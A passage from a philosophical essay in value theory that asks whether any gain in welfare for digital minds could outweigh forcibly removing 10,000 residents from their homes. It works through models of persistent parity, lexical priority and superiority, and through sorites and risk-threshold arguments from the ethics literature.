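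Suppose that humanity has 640 billion good years, or 80 for each of eight billion people, and that digital minds have a trillion. If each group's contribution to value is the square root of its good years, humanity contributes 800,000 units and the minds contribute a million. If the minds gained another 2.24 trillion good years, their contribution would rise to 1.8 million, enough to make up for the loss of all human welfare.

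The natural logarithm does better in this extreme case. It falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero, so no gain for the minds could make up for humanity losing everything. But it barely protects the residents, because they are a tiny part of humanity. Humanity loses 50,000 of its 640 billion good years when they are removed, and the minds can balance that loss by increasing their own trillion good years in the same proportion, or by about 78,000. That is less than even the lowest rate in the original exchange-rate example would require. Hong counts only welfare, so the indignity of the removal adds nothing to the loss.

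Hong's general definition would allow a function with a ceiling, and Hong considers a similar idea for groups, Thomas Hurka's view that adding members matters less as a group grows, so that raising average welfare eventually does more good than adding members. Such a limit would restrict the value gained by copying minds but not the gains to each individual mind, which are the super-beneficiaries' main advantage.

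Hong is also inclined to accept that worlds containing different groups are incomparable. If the computing site would house the first super-beneficiaries, H and W would therefore be incomparable whatever the value of *w*. But if Chang is right about incomparability, the government would then have no reasons to choose either option, and this incomparability would end once super-beneficiaries existed anywhere. Hong also admits the unwelcome implication that creating a new group by oppressing some people would not make the world worse.

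### How close W comes to being better

Cases of persistent parity can differ greatly. Reasonable weighings may be evenly split, or nearly all of them may favour W. Hájek and Rabinowicz distinguish such cases by degrees of commensurability. One thing is *almost better* than another if nearly all, but not all, permissible rankings place it higher. In the music example, two of the three rankings place each group of listeners above the one before, and they show that longer series can bring this share as close to 100% as we like. They think we easily mistake "almost better" for "better", which would explain why every step of Parfit's argument looks like an improvement.

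Counting rankings works when there are finitely many. When there are infinitely many, Hájek and Rabinowicz assign weights to sets of rankings, so that all the rankings together have a weight of 100%. More reasonable rankings can receive more weight. The weighings in the land case can be weighted in the same way.

Suppose the lexical model gives 30% of the weight to each of the three finite rates and 10% to the lexical weighing. Suppose the unbounded model gives half the weight to the rate of one million, a quarter to ten million, an eighth to 100 million, and so on. The table shows how much of the weight favours W.

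| Good years in W | Lexical model | Unbounded model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30% | 50% |
| 50 million | 60% | 75% |
| 50 billion | 90% | 96.9% |
| 5 trillion | 90% | 99.2% |
| 5 quadrillion | 90% | 99.9% |

In the unbounded model, the share favouring W approaches 100% without reaching it, so W eventually becomes almost better than H, whatever share below 100% we require for "almost". In the lexical model, the share stops at 90% because the weighing with the other 10% never favours W, however large the welfare gain. If that weighing had 60% of the weight, the share favouring W could never exceed 40%. A ceiling on welfare also limits the share, to the total weight of the weighings whose ceilings exceed the value of the loss.

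The result for the unbounded model holds for any weights that are countably additive, meaning that the combined weight of an infinite sequence of separate sets is the sum of their individual weights. Without this assumption, we could treat all the rates alike by giving each one a weight of zero while the whole collection has 100%. Only finitely many rates lie below any given value of *w*, so the share favouring W would be 0% however large the gain, and H would always be almost better than W. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow the assumption but don't insist on it. It is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that some rates are more reasonable than others, but the example shows how much can depend on the weights.

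In population ethics, *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) calls the proposal a step forward but argues that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only with serious drawbacks, partly because another argument reaches that conclusion from weaker assumptions. We can still use degrees to describe the land case, where nobody needs them to block a series of small steps.

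Hájek and Rabinowicz start from the value judgements we accept and look for a set of weights that fits them, so we can't use the weights to find out how close W is to being better unless we already have a view about it. Someone who thinks that ten billion good years make W almost better than H will give the lexical weighing little weight, and someone who finds the two evenly matched will give it about half.

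## Does parity itself block the gain, or the limit behind it?

Two of the three models of persistent parity include a weighing on which no amount of welfare makes up for the removals. One weighing gives dignity lexical priority, and another caps the value of welfare below the value of the loss. Perhaps this limit protects the residents, and parity adds nothing. Broome argues for a general version of this view in population ethics, and his argument applies to the land case with few changes.

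### A boundary that levels off

Broome considers populations in which everyone is equally well off, so the number of people and their level of wellbeing are enough to describe each one. He takes a very good population as his reference point and plots the region of populations better than it, with population size on the horizontal axis and wellbeing on the vertical axis. He calls the lower edge of this region the better boundary.

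Parfit's premise in the continuum argument is that, for any good population, some much larger population with slightly less good lives would be better. If so, the boundary must eventually fall as numbers grow. But it can keep falling without ever passing a certain level, just as the sequence 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, ... never reaches 1. Suppose the boundary levels off somewhere above lives that are barely worth living. Then no population of such lives, however large, is better than the reference population, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false even though Parfit's premise is true.

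The continuum argument leaves out this possibility. It assumes that if each population in a series is better than the last but has slightly less good lives, the series must eventually reach lives barely worth living. Broome calls this the Continuum Fallacy. The reductions in wellbeing may shrink so fast that the series never reaches such lives. He credits Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve with finding the same mistake in an argument by Larry Temkin about a series of pains from torture to the discomfort of a hangnail.

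### The land case redrawn

In the land case, the horizontal axis is *w* and the vertical axis is the residents' protection, scored from 0 to 100. At 100 the government leaves them alone. At 90 it might take a strip of common land after a fair hearing, and at 50 it might make them move but let them choose when and where. At 0 it removes them by force. H scores 100 for protection and has no welfare gain, and W scores 0 for protection.

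Suppose that only one weighing is admissible, so that no two options are on a par. This weighing scores an option by adding its protection to 40*w*/(*w* + 1 million) points for welfare. More good years always bring more points, but the points for welfare always stay below 40.

| Option | Good years | Protection | Points for welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| J | 1 million | 81 | 20 | 101 |
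| K | 3 million | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| L | 9 million | 67 | 36 | 103 |
| M | 99 million | 63.9 | 39.6 | 103.5 |
| W | 10 billion | 0 | Just under 40 | Just under 40 |

Each option from J to M is better than the one before, although it protects the residents less. We could extend this series forever without reaching a protection of 60, because an option at 60 has a total below 100 and is therefore worse than H. The better boundary of H falls from 80 at one million good years to 70 at three million and 60.4 at 99 million, but never reaches 60. W lies far below this boundary at every value of *w*.

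The series is persuasive because two similar claims are easy to confuse:

- For any option, there is some reduction in protection that enough extra welfare would make up for.
- There is some reduction in protection that enough extra welfare would make up for whatever option we start from.

If the second claim were true, a finite number of equal reductions would take us from H to W, and W would be better than H once *w* was large enough. In the example, only the first claim is true. Reducing M's protection by one point would leave it at 62.9, and the total would stay below 102.9 however many good years we added, whereas M's total is 103.5. Broome doubts that intuition can tell such claims apart, since they differ only in the order of "for any" and "there is". If he is right, the appeal of the small steps is poor evidence that W eventually becomes better than H.

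Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, thinks vagueness is often the most natural diagnosis of arguments like this. On this view, the point in the series where extra welfare stops making up for lost protection is vague. Broome replies that a cut-off can be hard to find without being vague. For example, in a row of coins where each is lighter than the last by too little for any scales to detect, there is a last coin above the average weight, even though nobody can find it.

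Broome's argument depends on the shape of the boundary, which is different in the land case. He assumes that adding people below some level of wellbeing does not make a population better, so a boundary in population ethics must stop falling somewhere. The question is whether it stops soon enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the land case, good years for digital minds always improve W, so nothing similar forces the boundary of H to stop before it reaches a protection of 0, and any limit has to come from the importance of dignity.

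Protection may also come in larger units than wellbeing does. Broome grants that the continuum argument would be valid if wellbeing came in indivisible units, since the reductions in wellbeing could not shrink for ever. He thinks this makes no practical difference because the units would be unimaginably small. But in the land case, we might measure protection by the number of residents who keep their homes. Then only 10,000 steps separate H from W, and if enough welfare could always make up for removing one more resident, W would eventually be better. Anyone who denies that W would eventually be better must hold that at some point no gain makes up for one more removal. Such a stopping point looks arbitrary in population ethics, but many defenders of dignity would put it at the first resident.

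### Does persistent parity depend on a limit?

So far no two options have been on a par. Broome argues that adding incommensurability wouldn't affect whether the large gain wins. If W stays on a par with H however large *w* becomes, then the boundary above which options are better than H never comes down to W's level of protection. If it did, enough welfare would carry W across it. So W can stay on a par with H only if there is a limit. That limit alone stops W from becoming better than H, whether the options below the boundary are worse than H or on a par with it. In the table, W never becomes better even though no options are on a par.

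In the land case, the first half of this argument is close to a definition, because "W never becomes better than H" and "the better boundary of H never reaches W's level of protection" mean the same thing. So the limit in the boundary can't by itself explain why W never becomes better, and we still have to ask what gives the boundary its shape.

Parity in general does not explain why dignity and welfare stay on a par as welfare grows, because parity usually ends when one option improves enough. In a chapter of the collection that Andersson and Herlitz edited, Henrik Andersson describes persistent parity as in tension with the chaining argument, one of the main reasons for believing in parity. The explanation must come from the particular values at stake. Andersson and Garcia (2025) defend an account of this sort in *Persistent Value Relations*. They treat superiority as one of several persistent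 relations, alongside stubborn kinds of equality and parity, and explain them all by the inherent properties of the things compared, without appealing to infinite or diminishing value. If their account is correct, the nature of dignity and welfare could explain both the parity and the limit.

### The demand that parity must not be redundant

Gustaf Arrhenius and Orri Stefánsson make a related complaint in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*. They say that anyone who uses incommensurability to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must not rely on an assumption that would avoid it without incommensurability. For example, critical-level utilitarianism holds that adding lives below a certain positive level of welfare makes the world worse. Someone who accepts it can already stop the series of populations at that level, and so does not need incommensurability.

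Arrhenius and Stefánsson then argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz can meet this demand only by accepting a serious drawback. They construct another route to the Repugnant Conclusion, which alternates between two kinds of step. The first adds people with good lives and raises everyone else's welfare, and the second evens out the resulting inequality. To block this route, they argue, Hájek and Rabinowicz must allow a permissible ranking that gives equality enormous weight, and so deny that the first kind of step is always an improvement.

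| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at a welfare of 50 |
| A+ | 1 million people at 52 and 1 million at 90 |
| B | 2 million people at 51 |

Suppose the ranking that gives so much weight to equality puts A above A+. B is at least as good as A, since it has more people, all better off than those in A and all equal. If A+ were better than B, it would also be better than A, so A+ cannot be better than B. But A+ and B have the same number of people, and everyone in A+ is better off than anyone in B. Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to give up even the weak version of the Pareto principle on which this makes A+ better.

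Defenders of dignity avoid this particular problem because they object to the forced removal in W, not to inequality, but they face a similar one. Suppose the government compensates the residents so generously that each of them ends up with more good years than before. W then gives both the residents and the minds more welfare, but H still ranks higher if dignity comes first. This conflict with the Pareto principle doesn't depend on parity, since anyone who thinks respect matters apart from welfare has to accept it in some cases.

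The demand itself does apply to the land case. A defender of dignity who says that reason *requires* us to refuse every gain doesn't need parity, because on that view H is simply better than W. Parity is needed if the defender says that reason *permits* us to refuse every gain, because then some people may also reasonably accept. To meet the demand, the case for refusing must be strong enough to make refusal reasonable but not so strong that it makes acceptance unreasonable.

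### Trumping, discontinuity and noninferiority

Griffin also described a relation weaker than trumping, which he called discontinuity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains both. Discontinuity means that *enough* of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. For example, Griffin suggested that fifty years of life at a very high level might outrank any number of years at a level barely worth living. Later writers call the same idea "superiority". Noninferiority is weaker still and means only that enough of one value is not worse than any amount of the other.

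| Relation between dignity and welfare | H compared with W as *w* grows | Must everyone refuse every gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Trumping | H is always better | Yes, even to prevent the smallest loss of dignity |
| Discontinuity, or superiority | H is always better if the loss is large enough | Yes, for a large enough loss |
| Noninferiority | W is never better | Not necessarily |
| Persistent parity | At first H is better, then the two are on a par | No |

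If H and W are on a par at every large value of *w*, then H is never worse than W but not always better, so persistent parity makes H noninferior but not superior to W.

None of these relations requires infinite value. In the single-weighing example, H is superior to every version of W, but its lead is always between 60 and 100 points. Superiority doesn't require lexical priority either. Broome considers lexical priority more troublesome, and Rawls, who introduced the idea of a lexical ordering, thought it could only be an approximation. In a lexical ranking, the slightest improvement in protection makes an option jump above others that offer vastly more welfare, which doesn't happen with Broome's boundary.

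Persistent parity claims less than superiority, as defenders of dignity can reply to Broome, but the difference gives H no extra protection. Both views say that W never becomes better than H, and superiority adds that H is better. Parfit, whose appeal to imprecision started this debate, described his aim as defending "a strong form of lexical superiority", which suggests that he was not content with the weaker claim.

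Claiming less leaves a defender with less to prove. As with the lexical model, it is enough that no gain is large enough under one admissible weighing, or that there are infinitely many admissible weighings and every gain falls short under at least one of them. Incommensurability is redundant here only in the sense that one of the weighings would block the gain if it were the only one. It still matters because the defender doesn't have to show that this weighing is correct.

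A weaker claim may also justify less in practice. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it plausible that we ought to choose an option if all permissible rankings but one put it higher, even though it is not strictly better. If so, a single permissible ranking that does not put W above H could prevent W from being better than H without giving a government sufficient reason to leave the residents where they are.

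### Can disagreement create the limit?

The unbounded model, in which the admissible rates are finite but have no ceiling, answers Broome more directly. Suppose that on each weighing, losing 1 point of protection lowers an option's value by a hundredth of the rate. The table shows the level of protection an option must exceed to be better than H. "None" means W itself is better.

| Good years gained | Rate of 1 million | Rate of 10 million | Rate of 100 million | Rate of 1 billion | All admissible rates together |
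|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | None | 80 | 98 | 99.8 | No loss allowed |
| 200 million | None | None | None | 80 | No loss allowed |
| 20 billion | None | None | None | None | No loss allowed |

On each weighing, the better boundary of H is a straight line that slopes down to 0, so no single weighing contains a limit. But an option is better than H overall only if it is better on every weighing. For any gain, the protection required gets closer to 100 as the rate rises. At 20 billion good years, for example, protection must exceed 80 at a rate of 100 billion and 98 at a rate of one trillion. The combined boundary is therefore a flat line at 100.

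Broome could rightly point out that this flat line is still a limit, and that W fails to be better because it lies below the line. But he also says that incommensurability has nothing to do with why the large gain never wins, and in this model that is false. If we make any one of the weighings compulsory, both the parity and the limit disappear, and W is better as soon as *w* exceeds the rate. The disagreement among the weighings creates the limit, so parity is not redundant.

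This answer is less useful to a defender of dignity than it may appear, because the flat line means that no gain, however large, could outweigh even the loss of a footpath. This result could be avoided if some finite gain were enough to outweigh a small loss on every weighing, and the gain required varied without limit between weighings only for serious losses. The combined boundary would then fall part of the way and level off.

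A deeper problem is that the weighings approach lexical priority. For any two options that differ in protection, however much they differ in welfare, all but finitely many of the weighings rank the one with more protection higher. This makes it even harder to accept the whole list but exclude the lexical weighing. Including it brings back the lexical model, to which Broome's objection does apply.

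### What makes it reasonable to refuse every gain?

The list of admissible weighings is an input to the models, so they can't settle whether it should include a weighing on which no gain is ever enough. The best-known case in which refusing every offer seems reasonable but not obligatory comes from Raz. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he imagines someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that regarding companionship as incommensurable with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Someone who doesn't regard them this way is not acting against reason and may have a fulfilling life, but not one with that kind of relationship. Raz therefore denies that companionship trumps money.

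Dignity fits this pattern badly, because people may choose to live without companionship but not without respecting others. If respecting the residents meant refusing every gain, everyone would have to refuse, and H would be better than W. A defender of parity must say instead that people can respect the residents either by holding that no benefit to others justifies overriding their say over their homes, or by requiring an enormous gain to justify it. Chang also objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in, and the importance of dignity should not vary with local custom.

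Griffin suggests another basis for refusal. He thinks a fully informed person may have a "basic preference" for a certain amount of life at a very high level over any amount at a very low level, without first estimating how much value each contains. Someone could therefore refuse every gain without assigning any value, let alone an infinite one, to the residents' homes. But Griffin is describing the preferences of a person choosing between lives. The residents may have a basic preference for staying, and the minds may have one for the computing site, but we can't infer from either preference how an impartial person should rank the two outcomes.

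A weighing should also rest on a value that people have reason to recognise, and give that value a credible weight. Arrhenius and Stefánsson apply a test like this when they consider whether Hájek and Rabinowicz could avoid the appeal to equality by saying that someone might prefer A to A+ because everyone in A has a fantastic life. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find this odd, since no traditional view about distribution gives special importance to everyone's life being fantastic. Dignity easily meets the requirement that people have reason to recognise the value.

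Its weight is harder to defend. Full lexical priority would require giving up a trillion good years to spare one resident a minor slight, which seems unreasonable. The single weighing in the example with J, K, L and M is more credible, because it lets large gains outweigh small losses of protection but not serious ones. It also needs no fixed line where serious violations begin. Its limit is 60 for H, but would be 50 if the residents started with a protection of 90. Broome makes the same point about populations. However, the limit does less for people who are already badly treated. If the residents' protection has fallen to 30 with no gain to anyone, W is better than leaving them as they are once *w* exceeds three million.

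A critic can't reject a weighing merely because it has a limit, since anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion accepts one too. They hold that no number of lives barely worth living is better than a good population. This comparison only partly supports defenders of dignity, because digital minds might have excellent lives. Someone can consistently think that no number of dull lives outweighs a good population but that enough wonderful lives would outweigh removing people from their homes. A defender must therefore say that even the best welfare is the wrong kind of thing to make up for overriding someone's say over her home.

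If that is the defender's reason, though, it seems to apply to everyone. Thoughtful people disagree about it, but that does not show that reason leaves the matter open. They may disagree because nobody knows which weighing is correct, and then either W eventually becomes better or it never does. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and so create a new reason to choose it. A society could commit itself in this way to never trading homes for welfare. But on her account such reasons arise only once the other reasons have failed to settle the choice, so the commitment can't show that H and W were already on a par.

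The most plausible reason for permitting different rates is that dignity and welfare both matter and nothing else settles exactly how much weight each should have. It is easy to believe that this leaves us free to use a rate of 100,000 or ten million good years, but much less clear that it leaves us free to refuse every gain, however large. If it is vague whether that refusal is rationally permissible, then at very large values of *w* it is also vague whether W is better than H.

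## What follows if no gain is ever large enough?

Suppose reason permits us to refuse every gain, so that H and W stay on a par however large *w* becomes. A defender of dignity then has to say what happens when the loss is smaller than the removals. Hardly anyone would deny that enough welfare could outweigh a minute's wait on one's own doorstep. But a long series of slight changes leads from that minute to a lifetime away from home.

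### One minute at a time

Suppose W keeps the residents out of their homes for 40 years, and consider milder versions in which the police let them return sooner. In the mildest, each resident waits on the doorstep for one minute. Each later version lasts a minute longer than the one before, so there are about 21 million versions in all. At each step we can add as many good years for digital minds as we like.

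If some gain outweighs a one-minute exclusion and no gain outweighs a 40-year one, then there is a shortest exclusion, in whole minutes, that no gain outweighs. Suppose it lasts 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. An exclusion of 43,199 minutes is then better than H when the gain is large enough, say a trillion good years. If adding one more minute and any number of good years made that option better still, the new option would also be better than H, because "better than" is transitive. But no 30-day exclusion is better than H. So once the digital minds have gained a trillion good years, no further gain makes up for one more minute of exclusion.

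Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved general results of this kind in *Millian Superiorities* (2005). Their weak superiority is Griffin's discontinuity, where enough of one thing outranks any amount of another. In strong superiority, a single object outranks any amount of the other. They ask whether, if the first object in a finite sequence is superior to the last, some object in the sequence must be superior to the next. For strong superiority, the answer is no. Their example has three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further object of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before.

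| Object | Value of one | Value of two | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A single A is better than any number of Cs, because 5 is more than 4. But enough Bs are better than one A, and enough Cs are better than one B.

Weak superiority does have to reappear between some pair of neighbours. In the table, two Bs are better than any number of Cs. In general, suppose that some number of As is better than any number of Cs. If those As are also better than any number of Bs, A is weakly superior to B. If they are not, some number of Bs is at least as good as those As and therefore better than any number of Cs, so B is weakly superior to C. Repeating this argument along a longer sequence always leads to two neighbours, one of which is weakly superior to the other.

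This proof assumes that if the As are not better than the Bs, the Bs are at least as good, which believers in parity deny. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore prove a second version that requires only transitivity. If some number of the first object in a series is not worse than any number of the last, then some number of one object is not worse than any number of the next. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* (2022), applies this result about noninferiority to a series of lives that runs from wonderful to barely worth living. Neighbouring lives in the series might differ by a single second of pain.

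Parity makes the result milder, because the defender need only say that the exclusion of 43,199 minutes isn't worse than any longer one, not that it is better. Thornley thinks this kind of parity is still peculiar. Suppose an employer offers you a contract for 39 hours and 59 minutes a week and another for 40 hours. At the same salary, the shorter week is better. Raising the salary for the longer week might make the two contracts incommensurable, but a further raise would surely make the longer week better. With the exclusions, extra good years can move the longer one from worse to on a par, but no number of them makes it better, although the two differ by only a minute.

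Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree with each other about what their theorem shows, and they leave the reader to choose between two conclusions. One is that small worsenings never add up to a radical difference, so apparent cases of superiority turn out not to be real when we examine them. The other is that weak superiority is a less drastic relation than it sounds and can hold between things of nearly equal value.

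The milder conclusion is plausible if the value of welfare has a ceiling. In the earlier weighing, welfare always adds less than 40 points to the score for protection, and H scores 100. An option with a protection score of 61 can therefore beat H by less than one point, and reducing its protection to 60 removes only that small lead. It also matters how much welfare the minds already have. In an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*, Broome and Rabinowicz define superiority relative to a starting point. For example, nourishment might come before any amount of entertainment while food is scarce, but entertainment might come first once food is plentiful. Similarly, further good years fail to compensate for a lost point of protection only when they can add almost nothing.

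This defence fails if every good year adds the same value. The exclusion of 43,199 minutes can then be better than H by as large a margin as we like, yet an exclusion one minute longer is no better than H.

### Vagueness and sharp lines

The natural reply is that this is a sorites puzzle, like that of the heap of sand, which never seems to stop being a heap when we take away one grain. Perhaps it is vague which is the shortest exclusion that no gain outweighs.

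Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), argues that the comparison with heaps is misleading. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of one situation, so we could draw an arbitrary line between them and lose nothing. Whether one outcome is better than another does not seem to be a matter of description. Pummer compares it to consciousness. As an anaesthetic slowly takes effect, it may be hard to find the moment when the patient loses consciousness, but at each moment there seems to be a fact about whether the patient is conscious.

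Pummer's other objection concerns what he calls hypersensitivity, where a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. For example, one additional mild obscenity might make someone deserve hell instead of heaven. Vagueness can make it indeterminate where the radical difference occurs, but it still occurs somewhere. If a hundred possible worlds were exactly alike in every natural respect, but 99 were very good and one was not good at all, nobody would find this easier to accept on learning that it is indeterminate which world is the exception. Likewise, if a single minute somewhere in the series cancels an enormous lead, it hardly helps that we can't say which minute it is.

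A defender could instead accept a sharp line, as the law often does, for example when it lets people vote from their eighteenth birthday. Pummer answers that one day of age does not make the difference by itself, since the law also treats the two ages differently. A legal limit of 30 days on temporary evacuations would work the same way. It would be a sensible convention, but it could not explain why the 43,200th minute mattered so much before anyone adopted the limit.

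The line can be drawn at consent, which does not depend on convention. The police override a resident's say over her home if they keep her out against her will, but not if she agrees to leave. They also override it if they make her wait on the doorstep for a minute. Drawing the line at consent therefore forbids every case in the series, and the defender would have to say that no gain outweighs a one-minute wait.

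Parity allows a better reply, because admissible weighings can set the limit at different lengths of exclusion. Suppose that weighings that refuse every gain beyond some length of exclusion have 10% of the total weight, and that their limits are spread evenly between one day and 100 days. For a very large gain, the share of the weight favouring the exclusion falls from 100% at one day to 90% at 100 days, about a tenth of a percentage point per day. No minute then makes a large difference to the overall comparison. The critic can still ask why reason should permit any of these weighings, since each has a minute that matters enormously. But someone who thinks that only one weighing is admissible can't spread the limit over different lengths at all.

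Thornley adds that the critics have a similar problem. Most of them are Archimedeans, who hold that enough of any good can outweigh any loss. Imagine a series of possible years for a digital mind, each with one more second of pain than the one before, running from a year that is just worth having to one that is not. For an Archimedean, enough years like the first outweigh the removals, but no number of years like the last does. So one extra second of pain must take us from years that can outweigh the removals to years that can't.

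Archimedeans can avoid a sharp boundary by saying that some years are neither good, bad nor exactly neutral. But Thornley shows that this also has a drawback. Given some plausible assumptions, for any heaven and any hell, however extreme, some number of these in-between lives is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell.

Thornley concludes that small steps give us little reason to prefer Archimedean views, which seems too generous to the defender of dignity. Years on either side of the Archimedean's boundary are worth almost nothing, so the extra second makes only a tiny difference to each of them, which becomes large only when multiplied by a vast number of years. But in the series of exclusions, one minute for each of 10,000 residents makes an unlimited difference. The argument from small steps is a real objection to persistent parity, though it also applies in part to opposing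 views.

### How small a loss is beyond compensation?

A defender could avoid the line by holding that no gain can outweigh an exclusion, however short. The unbounded model implies this, as the household and footpath examples showed. If the rates shrink in proportion to the loss, the rates for a millionth of the loss are 1, 10, 100 and so on without end.

Ten thousand people kept out for 40 years lose a total of 400,000 years at home. A millionth of that loss is one person kept out for about five months, and a billionth is one person kept out for three and a half hours. On the unbounded model, locking one resident out for an afternoon is on a par with every larger gain to digital minds, even a trillion trillion good years. If the rates stopped at 100 million, a tenth of a good year, or about five weeks in the life of one mind, would outweigh that afternoon.

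Defenders welcome part of this spread, since they want to protect one household as firmly as a town. Thornley explains why the protection extends to individuals. He assumes separability, the principle that we can compare what happens to some people without considering people the choice does not affect. In the land case, suppose that a billion good years would make up for removing any one resident, whatever had already happened to the others. The government could then remove all 10,000 in turn, adding a billion good years each time, and every step would be an improvement. By transitivity, removing everyone for ten trillion good years would be better than H. So if no gain outweighs removing everyone, no gain outweighs removing any one of them.

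The argument is much weaker when we apply it to minutes. Each resident has her own claim to her home, but she doesn't have a separate claim for each minute of exile. Someone who can never go home has lost a neighbourhood and a way of life, and 21 million separate one-minute waits on a doorstep would not add up to the same loss. A defender can therefore hold that dignity is separable between people but not between moments. This protects the single household without ruling out an afternoon's exile, but the defender still has to draw a line somewhere between an afternoon and 40 years.

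Ceilings on the value of welfare have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the removals were a loss of 9 units, and two admissible weighings capped the value of welfare at 8 and 12. If the loss is proportional to the number of people removed, removing 8,888 residents is a loss of just under 8 units, and a gain of about ten trillion good years outweighs it on both weighings. Removing 8,889 is a loss of just over 8 units, and no gain outweighs that on both. The ceiling therefore protects residents only when more than eight-ninths of them would be removed, so it doesn't protect a single household. A lower ceiling would protect smaller groups, but it would have to be below 0.0009 units to ensure that no gain could outweigh removing one resident.

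### When removal is only a risk

Governments seldom know in advance that a policy will force people out of their homes. Suppose all the residents have signed contracts to sell, but there is a small probability that an agent threatened them into signing. W is then a forced removal with that probability, and otherwise nobody has overridden anyone. The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. The table shows how many good years it takes to make W better than H.

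| Probability of forced removal | Rates up to 100 million | Ceilings of 8 and 12 | Unbounded rates, or a lexical weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100 million | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.13 million | No gain is enough |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1,125 | No gain is enough |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 1.1 | No gain is enough |

If the rates go no higher than 100 million, the protection shrinks in proportion to the risk, so a gain of slightly more than 100 good years justifies a one-in-a-million chance of the loss. The protection never shrinks if the rates are unbounded, however small the risk or the loss.

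The lexical weighing has the same result for a different reason. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why we should not model such a weighing by treating the more important loss as infinitely bad. Any chance of that loss would then be infinitely bad too, so a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient would be no worse than one with a 1% chance. Smith instead gives each option a separate score for each kind of value. We compare options by their expected score on the most important value and consider the next only to break a tie. This ranks the medicines correctly. But if lives come before headaches, it also forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the drive might kill someone.

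Real policies rarely carry exactly the same risk to dignity. A vaccination programme, a new railway and a tax office each carry some chance that an official will wrongly drive a family from its home. Unless two policies carry exactly the same risk, the safer one is better under the lexical weighing, however much welfare the other provides. If the other policy is better under any other admissible weighing, the two are on a par. So a vaccination programme that adds ten billion good years is on a par with no programme if it raises the chance of one forced removal by one in a billion. A government may choose either of two options that are on a par, so it may still run the programme. But it also follows that cancelling the programme would not be the worse choice, which is very hard to believe.

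We can still compare policies with exactly equal risks. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's edited collection, Rabinowicz asks how to compare gambles whose results are incommensurable. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the removals go ahead, and a government can choose between two plans.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Homes kept, 1 billion good years from elsewhere | Removals, 11 billion good years |
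| Plan Y | Removals, 10 billion good years | Homes kept, no gain |

Rabinowicz argues that plan X is better than plan Y, even though X's result is on a par with Y's whether the coin lands heads or tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping Y's two results would make Y neither better nor worse. After the swap, X's result is better than Y's by a billion good years whichever way the coin lands.

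Now suppose the coin is slightly biased and lands tails 50.0001% of the time, so the risk of removals is two in a million higher under X than under Y. Rabinowicz thinks X might well remain better after a slight change in the probabilities. With rates up to 100 million it does, because the extra risk offsets at most 200 good years and X still provides about a billion more than Y. With unbounded rates or a lexical weighing, even the smallest such bias puts the plans on a par.

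### Thresholds of probability

A defender might reply that tiny risks don't count. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) raised the problem of risk for absolutist theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. They imagine a skier who is about to cause a deadly avalanche, and rescuers who can stop it only by killing the skier and don't know whether the skier means any harm. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every view on which some considerations outweigh any quantity of others, including views about which outcomes are better. If such a view counts every risk, however small, it rules out almost everything. If it counts only certainties, it never applies, because nothing is completely certain. The remaining option is to set a probability threshold above which no gain can justify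 the risk.

In the land case, suppose the threshold is a one in a million chance of a forced removal, and a government is considering two computing sites that each carry a 0.6 in a million chance. Each risk is below the threshold, so if the gains are large, building each site is better than not building it, whether or not the government builds the other. By transitivity, building both is better than building neither. But building both carries a risk of about 1.2 in a million. That is above the threshold, so no gain makes building both better than building neither, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

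One possible repair is that the second site is no longer an improvement once the first exists, because their risks add up. Huemer objects with an example from criminal trials. Suppose that no benefit can justify a risk above 1% of punishing an innocent person, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.001%. If courts convict at that limit, the combined risk passes 1% after slightly more than a thousand convictions. On this view, any large country would have to stop punishing people. If we add up only the risks that each juror has personally taken, an experienced juror would need stronger proof than a new juror hearing the same case.

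The threshold could instead apply to each person separately, so that a policy is unacceptable only if it exposes some particular person to too high a risk. The courts would then be acceptable, but Huemer finds that this version has worse consequences in other cases. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier can end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. No civilian in those cities faces a risk above 10%, so the threshold permits destroying the city but forbids shooting the man.

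Martin Smith considers ignoring very improbable outcomes, but warns that this can make the whole theory unstable. If one of ten million identical pills is poisoned and the rest are painkillers, a cut-off of one in five million lets us ignore the chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill. But if we list a separate outcome for each pill, every outcome falls below the cut-off, and we have to ignore them all. Barrington (2022) likewise argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable possibilities creates serious problems for rational choice.

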